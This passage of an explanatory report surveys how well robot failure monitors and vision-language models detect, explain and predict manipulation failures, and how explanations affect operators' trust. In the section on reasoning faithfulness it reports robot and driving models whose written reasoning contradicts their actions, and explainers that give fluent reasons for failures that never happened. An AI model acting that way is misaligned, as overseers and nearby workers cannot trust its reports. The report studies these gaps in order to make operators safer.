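Most of MIND's alarms come too late to count as predictions. Half of its alarms for π0.5 in simulation came more than ten steps after the failure began. For OpenVLA, the typical delay was between 17 and 28 steps. Ten steps would take half a second at the physical robot's rate of 20 steps per second. The researchers date the start of a failure to when the robot drops the object for the last time, or when it hasn't reached a stage that 90% of successful runs have reached by then, whichever comes first. An alarm could therefore come after a failure begins but before any damage, but the researchers didn't measure this.

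The notes were much worse at identifying the type of failure. For OpenVLA, they gave the right type in 15 of 48 failures, compared with 16 for a fixed rule applied to the same record. For the stove, the labels showed the true type of only eight of the 11 failures, because the robot's hand hid the lid in the other three. The notes were right about three of those eight. They often confused a lid that the robot never grasped with one that it grasped but didn't put in place, because the features for holding the lid were briefly active in both cases. For the cups, the notes described at most two of the eight successful runs as normal.

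Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which doesn't cover the stages that would distinguish the types. That is plausible, since the fixed rule did no better. Causal networks and assumption checkers have the same limitation, because somebody has to think of the concept first. With MIND, the policy also has to represent the concept. A policy that can't detect oil by sight or touch will have no feature for it, even if the engineers put oil on the list.

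### Tracing a failure back to the training data

An engineer who wants to know why the policy learned to close the gripper early may find part of the answer in its training demonstrations. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses influence functions to identify which demonstrations were responsible. An influence function estimates, without retraining the policy, how its behaviour would change if one demonstration had slightly more or less weight in training. By combining these estimates with the results of test runs, engineers can find and remove demonstrations that make failures more likely, or collect more of the kind that help.

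At the housing station, the engineers might find that every influential demonstration used a dry housing. The worker can't retrain a robot during a shift, so the method would suit the maintenance engineer's report better than the operator's screen.

### Asking a language model what happened

The other method explains the recording without examining the policy's internals. An early version, *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), turned the recording into text for a language model, GPT-4. Software identified the objects in each camera image and their relative positions, and a separate model labelled the sounds. The language model then checked the robot's subgoals one at a time. When it found an unmet subgoal, REFLECT gave it a fuller history and prompted it to explain the cause.

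In one example, a simulated robot boiling water tries to put a pot on the stove at 44 seconds, but its gripper is empty. The history includes the sound of something hitting the floor at 36 seconds, so the model's explanation is that the robot dropped the pot on its way to the stove. This explanation comes after the run, when the water may already have spilled.

In simulation, where REFLECT had perfect information about the objects, human judges rated its explanations as correct and informative for 88% of failed actions and 84% of faulty plans. With a real robot arm, the figures were 69% and 79%, or 11 of 16 and 11 of 14 by our count. Without sound input, the system explained only eight of those 16 failed actions. Liu and colleagues also found that explanations improved a language model's recovery plans. After failed actions in simulation, 79% of its plans succeeded with the explanation and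 42% without it.

REFLECT is less effective for failures of fine control, because a text list of objects and positions leaves out most of the movement. For example, the text is the same whether a bowl sits straight or slightly crooked in the gripper.

### Training on failures made to order

Later systems gave the images directly to a vision-language model trained on examples of failures. Recordings of robots mostly show successes, so researchers had to create the failures. For *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) took successful runs of 79 simulated tasks and spoiled them in seven ways, for example by leaving the gripper open, turning it to the wrong angle or loosening its grip partway through. This produced 49,000 training examples, each with a sentence naming the mistake.

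In 64% of the cases from REFLECT's collection of real robot failures, AHA correctly judged whether the robot had succeeded, compared with 57% for GPT-4o given five examples. When another language model scored how closely each explanation matched the correct one in meaning, AHA got 0.47 out of 1 and GPT-4o got 0.42. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the mistakes in its training data. Those mistakes include a loosened grip, so AHA could learn to report that an object slipped, but none of the training sentences would teach it to look for oil.

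Written explanations take more work to collect than success-or-failure labels, because a person has to write them, while the labels can often be taken from the robot's own logs. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a model that learns from many such labels and only a few written explanations. One part of the network predicts whether the run failed, and another generates the reason. Each part then revises its answer using the other's, for up to three more rounds. ARMOR repeats this process several times in parallel and keeps the answer with the highest certainty.

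| Test set | Runs judged correctly | Match with the correct reason, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, RLBench | 92% | 0.72 |
| Simulated, ManiSkill | 99% | 0.67 |
| Real warehouse, Sparrow | 73% | 0.50 |
| Real warehouse, ARMBench | 73% | 0.70 |

These match scores measure similarity, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the reasons were right. An explanation that names the right object but the wrong fault could get partial credit. ARMOR's advantage over general models varies. On ARMBench, Claude 3.7, a general model given three examples, scored 0.69 for its reasons, almost the same as ARMOR.

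The extra rounds raised the match score on RLBench from 0.48 to 0.72. But Qi and colleagues observed that the reason usually changes to fit the verdict, because the verdict tends to be more reliable. When the verdict is wrong, the extra rounds could produce a well-written reason for a failure that never happened.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name trained on 36,000 examples, many of them recordings of real robots. To turn a recording of a success into a failure, the team often kept the images and changed the instruction, so that the robot appeared to have done the wrong thing. They also replaced the final image with the first, so that nothing appeared to have happened. A larger model wrote step-by-step reasoning for each example. Guardian writes similar reasoning before it gives its verdict of success or failure, and the robot can use that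 reasoning as a hint when it plans again.

Guardian can check a plan before the robot moves, and then check each step by comparing images from before and after it. It judged 70% and 89% of plans correctly on two sets of real robot data it had not seen before, and 77%, 85% and 86% of finished steps correctly on three sets. These figures measure only whether the verdict was correct, so Guardian could correctly reject a plan and still give the wrong reason.

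Some researchers doubt that written reasons are the best way to help the robot itself. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) presents a large benchmark of questions about what went wrong in real recordings and why, and notes that current VLA policies are poor at following corrections given in words. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each failure with a recovery movement that the robot can carry out. An operator shouldn't assume that a robot will act on the reason it displays, because that reason and the robot's next movement may come from different parts of the system.

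### Can these models tell that anything went wrong?

A model must detect a failure before it can explain it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models could tell failed robot attempts from successful ones, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77%, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures.

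In the FailBench test, the five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general model except the smallest. Guardian scored 63%. It did best, at 85%, on failures that its own team had made with the procedure used for its training data. I-FailSense (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) was designed to give a verdict without a reason. It was 90% accurate on its creators' simulated data and 74% accurate on real recordings after a little extra training, but the version in FailBench scored 50%, no better than guessing. The test didn't include ARMOR, and newer general models may well do better than the ones it did include.

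The models' performance depended more on the type of evidence than on the type of robot. They did well when they could judge the result from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two things were touching, as when a peg stops just short of its hole or a gripper looks closed but holds nothing. No model scored above 60% on precise assembly tasks. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best model's average by only about two points.

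Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear, and that wrong answers came with longer reasoning. With the housing, half a millimetre of creep between rubber and metal is very hard to see, so a model may miss it and answer "success". If the model also gives a long, detailed explanation, a worker may take that as a sign that it has looked carefully.

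### Which hand was late?

*Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) combines the two methods by comparing a model's answers with its internal state. In its simulated task, one robot arm turns a key while the other pushes the door, and the door opens only if both act at the same time. The task can fail because either arm is late, the push is too weak, or the key slips out of its socket while the gripper still holds it. The simulator records the true cause of each of the 584 failures.

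An open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, was shown two images from each attempt and asked, in three different ways, whether a particular hand had been late. The scores below are on the same scale as the AUROC above.

| Question | Lowest score over three wordings | Highest score over three wordings | Score from the model's internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the hand with the key late? | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
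| Was the pushing hand late? | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The model contained the information all along, but whether its answer included it depended on how the question was worded. This is awkward for a "why?" button, since operators won't all phrase a question the same way. Engineers could choose the wording in advance, but to find out which wording works, they would first need failures with known causes.

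The model's answers about the slipping key were no better than guessing (0.48), although a simple classifier scored 0.77 with images from the same camera. A classifier that read the torque at the wrist of the hand holding the key scored 0.97. But a sensor on only one arm can be misleading. If the hand with the key is late, the pushing hand meets the same resistance as it would from a stiff lock. A robot that relied only on the pushing hand's sensor would push harder, which could endanger a person near the door.

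Sensor readings were not always enough to identify why an attempt failed. In 119 attempts, one hand was late and the push was also too weak. When the late hand was the one with the key, these attempts looked exactly like attempts in which that hand was late but the push was strong enough. The key and the push never coincided, so no reading showed how much force the lock needed. An accurate explanation in these cases would be "one hand was late, and the push may also have been too weak."

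That answer was nearly as useful as the true cause. The robot had two tries at each of 386 failures. It repaired 211 when it settled on a single cause. When it corrected the obvious cause first, and then both causes if that didn't work, it repaired 297, as many as when it was given the true cause. Having the true cause still saved time, with 289 repairs on the first try instead of 200. If a person is within reach, we would want the robot to ask before the second try, because it may push harder than on the first.

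### Can any of them explain a failure before it happens?

| System | When the explanation comes | How well it names the cause |
|---|---|---|
| MIND | Usually soon after the failure begins | 15 of 48 simulated failures with OpenVLA, 3 of 8 with a real stove task |
| REFLECT | After the run | 69% of failed actions and 79% of faulty plans with a real robot |
| AHA | After a step of the task | Match score of 0.47 on real failures |
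| ARMOR | After the attempt | Match scores of 0.50 and 0.70 on real failures |
| Guardian | Before the run for plans, after each step for actions | Figures above cover only the verdict |

The percentages and the match scores aren't comparable, and REFLECT had only 30 real failures to explain. Guardian's check of the plan is the only explanation in the table that reliably comes before the robot acts. It can catch a plan that lifts the housing before closing the gripper, but a good plan can still fail on an oily surface. The grasp model of Alvanpour and colleagues is still the clearest example of a prediction about the physical grasp, because it has to assess the grasp before the grasp fails.

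ARMOR takes 8 to 11 seconds to answer each question, even on eight data-centre processors, so the explanation would have appeared at least five seconds after the housing hit the floor.

The slower systems could still prevent an injury if they explained an early step before a later one became dangerous. After gripping the housing, the robot could hold it over the stand for ten seconds while a model checks the grasp, and the worker would reach underneath only after the check. A camera could reveal a housing that sits crooked or is the wrong variant. We would rely on force and creep sensors to check the grip itself, because the best vision-language models judged contact so badly. The software could then report grip problems using sentences that engineers had written in advance, such as "The housing is slipping, cause unknown", and use the vision-language model only to describe what the cameras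 show.

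## How can anyone tell whether the explanation is true?

Suppose the robot warns, "The housing will drop because its left side is oily. Grip it at 170 newtons." This warning can be wrong in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| What is wrong | Example at the workstation | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm is false | The housing would have stayed up | Let the robot go on holding it, with nobody underneath |
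| The named cause is wrong | The housing is dry but weighs 16 kg | Create faults on purpose and compare them with the robot's answers |
| The cause is right but didn't trigger the alarm | The housing is oily, but the monitor reacted to the worker's new gloves | Remove the oil, then separately change the gloves, and see which one silences the alarm |
| The advice doesn't follow from the cause | At 170 newtons per jaw, friction on an oily housing carries only 102 newtons, and the part weighs 118 | Follow the advice and see whether the housing holds |

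The error about the gloves is the hardest to notice because the worker finds oil, as predicted, and concludes that the explanation can be trusted. But the next oily housing may not trigger an alarm if the worker is wearing the old gloves.

An explanation can also be faithful and still wrong. MIND's language model answered questions about what the policy had represented, and Ahmed and colleagues report that 85 to 89% of its answers matched the record. But the model's notes usually gave the wrong type of failure.

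### Creating faults with a known answer

Engineers can test whether the explanation names the right cause by creating the faults themselves. They can oil ten housings, bolt extra weight inside ten more and offset the force sensor for another ten, so they know the true cause in each case.

A fault doesn't always lead to a failure, though. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful robot runs, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and carried out each altered run before labelling it. In one set of simulated tests, 1,196 of 1,680 altered runs still succeeded. Similarly, if the engineers labelled an oily housing gripped at 200 newtons a failure without trying it, they would mark the robot wrong for correctly giving no warning.

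When a failure happens by itself, somebody has to decide what caused it. The oil, the washing line that left it there and the policy's training on dry housings are all reasonable answers. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) defines the primary cause as the earliest error that the robot didn't recover from and that kept it from finishing the task. After an AI model suggests candidates, three people apply this definition to each failed run. Diagnostic software can easily miss the earliest error. *F4R* (2026) describes two wrong diagnoses in which its system identified an obvious later consequence as the cause instead of the mistake that led to it.

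The score also needs a baseline. If 80% of the drops at a plant come from oil, a robot that always answers "oil" is right 80% of the time. The score also depends on the mix of faults. Pacaud and colleagues report that Guardian caught 86% of failures in which the gripper hadn't closed but only 61% of those in which the object ended up in the wrong place or state. A test made up of obvious faults would therefore overstate its accuracy. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of failures in chemistry laboratories, four general vision-language models picked the right type of failure in 31 to 42% of cases.

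### Changing the factor that the explanation names

If oil triggered the alarm, removing the oil should lower the alarm's score. Researchers first applied this kind of reasoning to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a neural network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers. For a simple model,

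f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

one standard explanation is the pair of weights itself, so it has to change when the weights do. A map that looks the same after the scrambling can't be explaining what the network learned, and some popular methods did produce such maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the verdict depends partly on the images. When the researchers used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, a method called guided backpropagation passed. They also point out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like.

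*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to explanations in words:

1. Software removes one object from a photograph, such as a backpack, and fills in the background.
2. A vision-language model answers the same question about both versions and explains each answer.
3. The researchers measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers shifted.
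4. They check whether either explanation mentions the object.

If the explanations are faithful, the model should mention an object more often when removing it from the image changes the answer probabilities a lot. Across eight models and about 5,300 pairs of images, the explanations didn't reliably follow this pattern. Some left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities greatly, and others mentioned an object whose removal hardly changed them.

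The researchers also ran photographs through the same editing software without removing anything, because the editing alone might change the answer. The test of the housing needs a similar control. Wiping the housing means taking it out of the gripper and putting it back, and the new grip alone might stop the creep. Engineers should therefore regrip some oily housings without wiping them and compare them with the wiped ones.

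They also need to measure both the alarm's score and whether the housing drops, because a change can silence the alarm without removing the danger. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) makes this distinction for a model that predicts whether battlefield casualties will survive. Its software finds a treatment that changes the model's prediction, then tries the same treatment in a separate simulator of the human body.

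A picture shown with the warning also needs testing. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), researchers tested models that used images as steps in their reasoning. The models' answers stayed nearly the same when the images were corrupted, but not when the text was changed. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases in which models attended to the right part of an image but described it wrongly. A highlight around the oily patch is therefore weak evidence that the sentence beside it is right.

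Engineers with access to the policy's internals can test an explanation by changing a feature inside the policy rather than the robot's surroundings. Ahmed and colleagues forced on one feature at a time in OpenVLA and watched how the arm moved. For 12 of 14 movements, this raised the share of steps in the direction the feature was named for from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, forcing on the feature named for moving forward along one axis cut the share of such steps from 36% to 6%, while the share was 48% when the researchers forced on random features. The feature's activation correctly predicted when the policy was about to move that way, but using the feature to steer the arm would have sent it in the opposite direction.

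### Do robots act on the reasoning they write?

Some VLA policies write a few sentences of reasoning before each movement, which can look like an explanation. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between this written plan and the physical result of the robot's movements.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured this gap for a policy called DeepThinkVLA. Each time the simulated robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, they checked its fingers during the next ten steps. The fingers moved as stated 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time and otherwise stayed within 2 millimetres. Some of the stillness may not contradict what the robot wrote, since a hand that is already closed has no need to move, but the opposite movements are harder to explain. When the robot wrote that it would release an object,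 it closed its hand nearly three times as often as it opened it.

Karnik and colleagues then replaced the reasoning in 100 simulated runs. The robot succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. The differences weren't significant. The replacements did change some of the gripper's commands, but not in the direction the words described.

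Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested the same policy and found that its reasoning mattered a great deal. They swapped object names, for example replacing "stove" with "cream cheese box", on ten tasks that all start from the same scene.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
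| Objects swapped | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On these ten tasks, the robot can't tell from the picture alone which object to go for, so it has to rely on the words. On the other three sets of tasks that Trinh and colleagues tried, swapping the names in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 percentage points, a drop that Karnik and colleagues could easily have missed with 100 runs. We conclude that this policy's reasoning can influence which object the robot picks but is a poor guide to what its gripper will do next, which matters more to the worker under the housing.

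With other policies, correcting the reasoning can change the behavior. Karnik and colleagues also corrected the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, while it drove in simulation, and its collision rate in the harder scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. But a policy that acts on its reasoning can still be unsafe if that reasoning misses a hazard. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 66 driving scenes with hazards painted in, such as a falling cyclist. The models both mentioned the hazard and planned a suitable path in only 5 to 8% of cases. Alpamayo was at the lower end of that range and mostly didn't mention the hazard at all. One of the other models wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

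Foutter and colleagues warn that even perfect agreement between words and movements wouldn't prove that the words produced the movements. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong reasoning before a driving model chose its direction, and its score fell from 72 to 12 out of 100. Performance improved when they had models choose first and explain afterwards. An explanation written after the decision can't have caused it, but it may still identify the right evidence. In the tests with edited photographs, explanations that came after the answer followed the evidence more closely than those that came before.

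### The same oil should get the same answer

An explanation that changes when nothing relevant has changed is unreliable. Engineers can easily check for this by retraining the monitor on a slightly different selection of runs or by playing the same recording twice. The main concept behind a MIND alarm usually stayed the same after such retraining. The names were less stable. When Ahmed and colleagues rebuilt OpenVLA's list of features from a different random start, 81 to 83% of the named features reappeared, and 73% of those kept their names.

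The engineers should then vary what shouldn't matter, such as the lighting, the type of housing, and the worker's build and clothing. If the oil is still there, the robot's explanation should still give it as the cause. The engineers also have to vary what should matter, such as whether there is oil, because a robot that gives oil as the cause every time would pass the first test.

### Nobody sees the failure that the operator prevented

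The tests so far take place before the robot starts work. Its warnings are harder to check once it is working, because if it lowers the housing onto the stand at every warning, nobody can know whether the housing would otherwise have fallen.

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 handovers would have failed, and the monitor raised about 58 alarms, 9 of them true. Suppose that putting the part down after an alarm always prevents the drop. The plant's log then contains one drop, in a run without an alarm, and no drops in the 58 runs with alarms. The alarms prevented nine drops, but the log is also consistent with none or 58, so a manager who counts drops could conclude that every alarm was false, and the monitor's manufacturer could claim 58 prevented accidents. If engineers label the 58 runs as successes and retrain the monitor on this log, it may learn to ignore the patterns that come before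 a drop.

*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) analyses the same problem for alerts that prompt someone to step in. Even a careful estimate gives only an upper limit on the number of bad outcomes the alerts could have prevented, because it assumes that stepping in always works.

When the worker pulls both arms out, the grip doesn't change, so the housing still drops or stays up as it would have anyway. Only a firmer grip or a move to the stand hides what would have happened. After such a move, the worker can still check for oil, but finding some doesn't prove that the housing would have slipped.

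### Replaying the run

Simulation can estimate part of what would have happened if the robot or a person had acted differently. When a safety driver took over from one of its self-driving cars, Waymo simulated the next few seconds without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) calls the results "informative, but not definitive", partly because simulated people don't behave exactly like real ones. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) replays recorded traffic but changes the car's action. This suits questions about roughly the next second, because other drivers would take about that long to react to the change.

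A more basic problem with simulating the housing is that nobody knows the coefficient of friction, which the simulator needs. The simulated housing drops if the engineers enter 0.3 and stays up if they enter 0.5.

Learned simulators, known as world models, predict the future from recordings, so nobody has to enter such numbers, but they tend to predict success. Xu and colleagues found that one model predicted success for about 80% of the action sequences that had actually failed. If a plant used a simulator with that error rate to judge the nine true alarms, it would dismiss about seven of them. Training on the altered runs cut the error rate to between 30 and 43%, and on a physical robot arm it fell from 90 to 33%. In the version that reached 30%, however, the share of successful runs rated as failures rose from 31 to 38%.

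Replay can also test advice. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this for AI agents that handle refunds and recalls in a simulated online shop. After a failed run, a second model picks one step and suggests a different action. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step and lets the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the original one. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original, so the second model gets no credit for runs that would have recovered anyway. The best model scored 51 percentage points.

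A good score shows that the advice works, but the diagnosis could still be wrong. For example, "Put the housing on the stand" works whether the problem is oil, excess weight or a faulty sensor. Canale and Soulis also found that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best models at repairing failed runs afterwards, was the worst of five at intervening during a run. A robot's explanations should therefore be tested during the task as well as on recordings.

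Unlike the online shop, an oily housing that has slipped can't be restored exactly, because slipping smears the oil. The closest physical equivalent is to prepare many oily housings, follow the advice for a random half of them, and repeat the original grip with the rest.

### Letting some alarms run their course

A plant can also check whether an alarm was right by not acting on it. Engineers would put a catch frame and a pair of dummy arms under the housing, keep people away, and let the robot keep holding the housing after each alarm. At the rates above, they would need about 195 alarms to see 30 real drops. That would take 3,300 handovers, or about seven eight-hour shifts at one handover a minute. If the drops were split evenly among three causes, there would be only ten for each.

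If a plant can use only some of its alarms for trials, it should pick them at random, because people would tend to pick those that look harmless. Results from trials with dummy arms may not carry over to a shared task, because dummy arms don't move like a worker's. Surgeons can't run such trials on patients.

### Three good warnings out of 58

The errors multiply. If a third of the nine true alarms name the right cause, roughly MIND's result with OpenVLA, then only three of the 58 alarms give a correct reason for a real failure:

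share with a correct reason = share of alarms that are true × share of those with the right cause

Here that is 15% × 33%, or about 5%. The table shows what would raise or lower it.

| Change | True alarms | Right cause, if true | Correct reason for a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 33% | 5% |
| Robot fails in 0.1% of handovers, not 1% | 2% | 33% | 0.6% |
| Robot fails in 4% of handovers | 43% | 33% | 14% |
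| Diagnosis is always right | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| False alarms in 0.9% of good runs, not 5% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| False alarms in 0.9%, right cause twice as often | 50% | 67% | 33% |

Cutting the false alarms helps slightly more than a perfect diagnosis would. The share falls further if some of the advice is wrong.

These figures combine an invented monitor with a result from simulated kitchen tasks, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict how any real robot will perform. The right-hand column is also a little too strict, because a false alarm may point to real oil on a housing that would have held, and the oil is still worth wiping off.

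The robot can make the reasons it gives more likely to be right by reporting "cause unknown" when it can't identify the cause. If it did this for 38 of the 58 alarms and kept its three correct reasons among the other 20, 15% of the reasons it gave would be right instead of 5%.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

Conformal prediction can limit false alarms, and engineers could also use it to make the robot give a short list of possible causes, such as "oil or excess weight", instead of just one. They would set the threshold for including a cause using past failures with known causes, so that the list contains the true cause in, say, 90% of similar failures. The worker would then follow instructions that are safe for every cause on the list. The 90% guarantee means little unless the lists are short, because a list of every possible cause would always contain the true one.

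This guarantee covers only real failures. To cover false alarms too, "nothing is wrong" would have to be one of the possible entries. The guarantee is also an average across all causes. If one failure in ten comes from a faulty sensor, the robot could miss every sensor fault and still reach 90%. Each cause therefore needs its own threshold, but rare causes have few recorded failures from which to set one.

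*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the formula for how much this matters. With n recorded failures and a target of 90%, the share of future failures for which the list is right follows a

Beta(m, n − m + 1)

distribution, where m is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. By our calculation, 19 recorded sensor faults would give a true figure that usually lies between 77% and 98%. With 99, it would usually lie between about 85% and 94%. At one sensor-related drop per 1,000 handovers, the first 19 would take about 40 shifts to collect, provided that nobody prevented any of them. Engineers could create sensor faults much faster, but the guarantee would then hold only for faults like the ones they created.

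Even a perfect list wouldn't show what triggered the alarm or whether the advice works, so those claims would need their own tests and guarantees. For a rare and dangerous fault, such as a force sensor giving wrong readings, we would install a second sensor and compare the two, so the worker has a check that doesn't depend on the explanation.

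## Can an explanation lead the operator to a worse decision?

At the handover station, only about three of the 58 alarms would come with a correct explanation of a real failure. The harm from the other 55 depends on how the worker responds. People often follow an AI system when it is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. The opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is underreliance. Explanations can increase overreliance, but they can also reduce it if they make the system's mistakes easy to see.

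### A small average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles on whether explanations improve people's decisions. In the main comparison, 7,706 participants received advice from an AI system either with or without an explanation. Those with explanations were more accurate by 0.09 standard deviations, which means the average person with an explanation does better than about 54% of people who get only the advice. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Explanations similar to contrastive ones also made no significant difference (−0.02).

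Advice with an explanation improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of the benefit comes from the advice. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, likewise found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results and the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

Haag's analysis covers accuracy but not reliance. A small average effect could hide two larger ones if explanations help when the system is right and hurt when it is wrong.

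*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that pattern in an older set of experiments. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

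On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. The explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Results on the law questions were similar. On the book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less there because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

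Results for fluent written explanations are mixed. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding analyses written by a language model didn't significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found more overreliance with explanations, and attributed part of the increase to people trusting the system more and feeling that they understood it better.

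### When the mistake is easy to see

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from being right. In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could catch the mistake.

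In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance, because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Listing the route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance.

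The worker under the housing has a much stronger reason to check the explanation than 50 cents, but no time to do so until the arms are clear. The explanation is also harder to check than a maze route, because a false route visibly crosses a wall, while a false sentence about oil looks just like a true one. The maze results therefore support giving the worker evidence that would look different if the robot were wrong, but not longer sentences.

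### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire in the best-known experiment on overtrust in a physical robot (*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, 2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled an "Emergency Guide Robot" that led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled there twice. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had used to enter.

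All 26 participants in the main test followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. In smaller follow-up tests, people questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The robot gave no reasons, so the experiment tested trust in robots, not the effect of explanations. The back exit was also real, so it's hard to call following the robot in the main test a mistake. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also considered that participants may have known they weren't in danger, or may have followed the robot out of politeness or because they thought the experiment required it.

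Later studies found that people sometimes follow a robot readily and sometimes lose trust in it. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, and 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. But in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues report that a humanoid robot lost trust and influence when it interrupted people or made illogical suggestions. Their 50 participants were all young men, and the task was a conversation. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), younger adults trusted a robot less when it began to make errors while bathing them, but their trust recovered even though the errors continued. Operators who have seen a robot fail may therefore still come to trust it too much.

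*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated drone mission in which 135 people judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their judgement 58% of the time, even though the robot had told them that it could be wrong, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

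### Do the robot's reasons matter?

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study, varied the reason a robot gave in a computer-simulated evacuation. The robot first led people to a meeting room by a needlessly long route. When the emergency began, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other.

| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
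|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Only the last two messages did significantly better than no message, so the evidence is weak that an empty reason persuades people and stronger that a relevant one does. The effect of relevant reasons is also more worrying, because the most persuasive reason was misleading when both exits were equally far away.

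A detailed explanation can change what people believe without changing what they decide. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot that tells a user to take medication at 4 p.m., although the user remembers 5 p.m. Of those who chose one of the two times, 68% chose the robot's. When the robot gave no reason, half of the participants blamed the user's memory. When it gave a detailed explanation with records, only 22% did, and 35% suspected somebody had changed the robot's information, up from 5%. But the explanation didn't significantly change which time people chose. The video doesn't establish who was right, so the 68% doesn't measure overreliance. Still, some people chose the robot's time even though they suspected its information was wrong.

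### Four risks beside a moving arm

None of these experiments involved an operator standing next to a dangerous machine. They measured some of what could go wrong in that situation, and the rest is inference.

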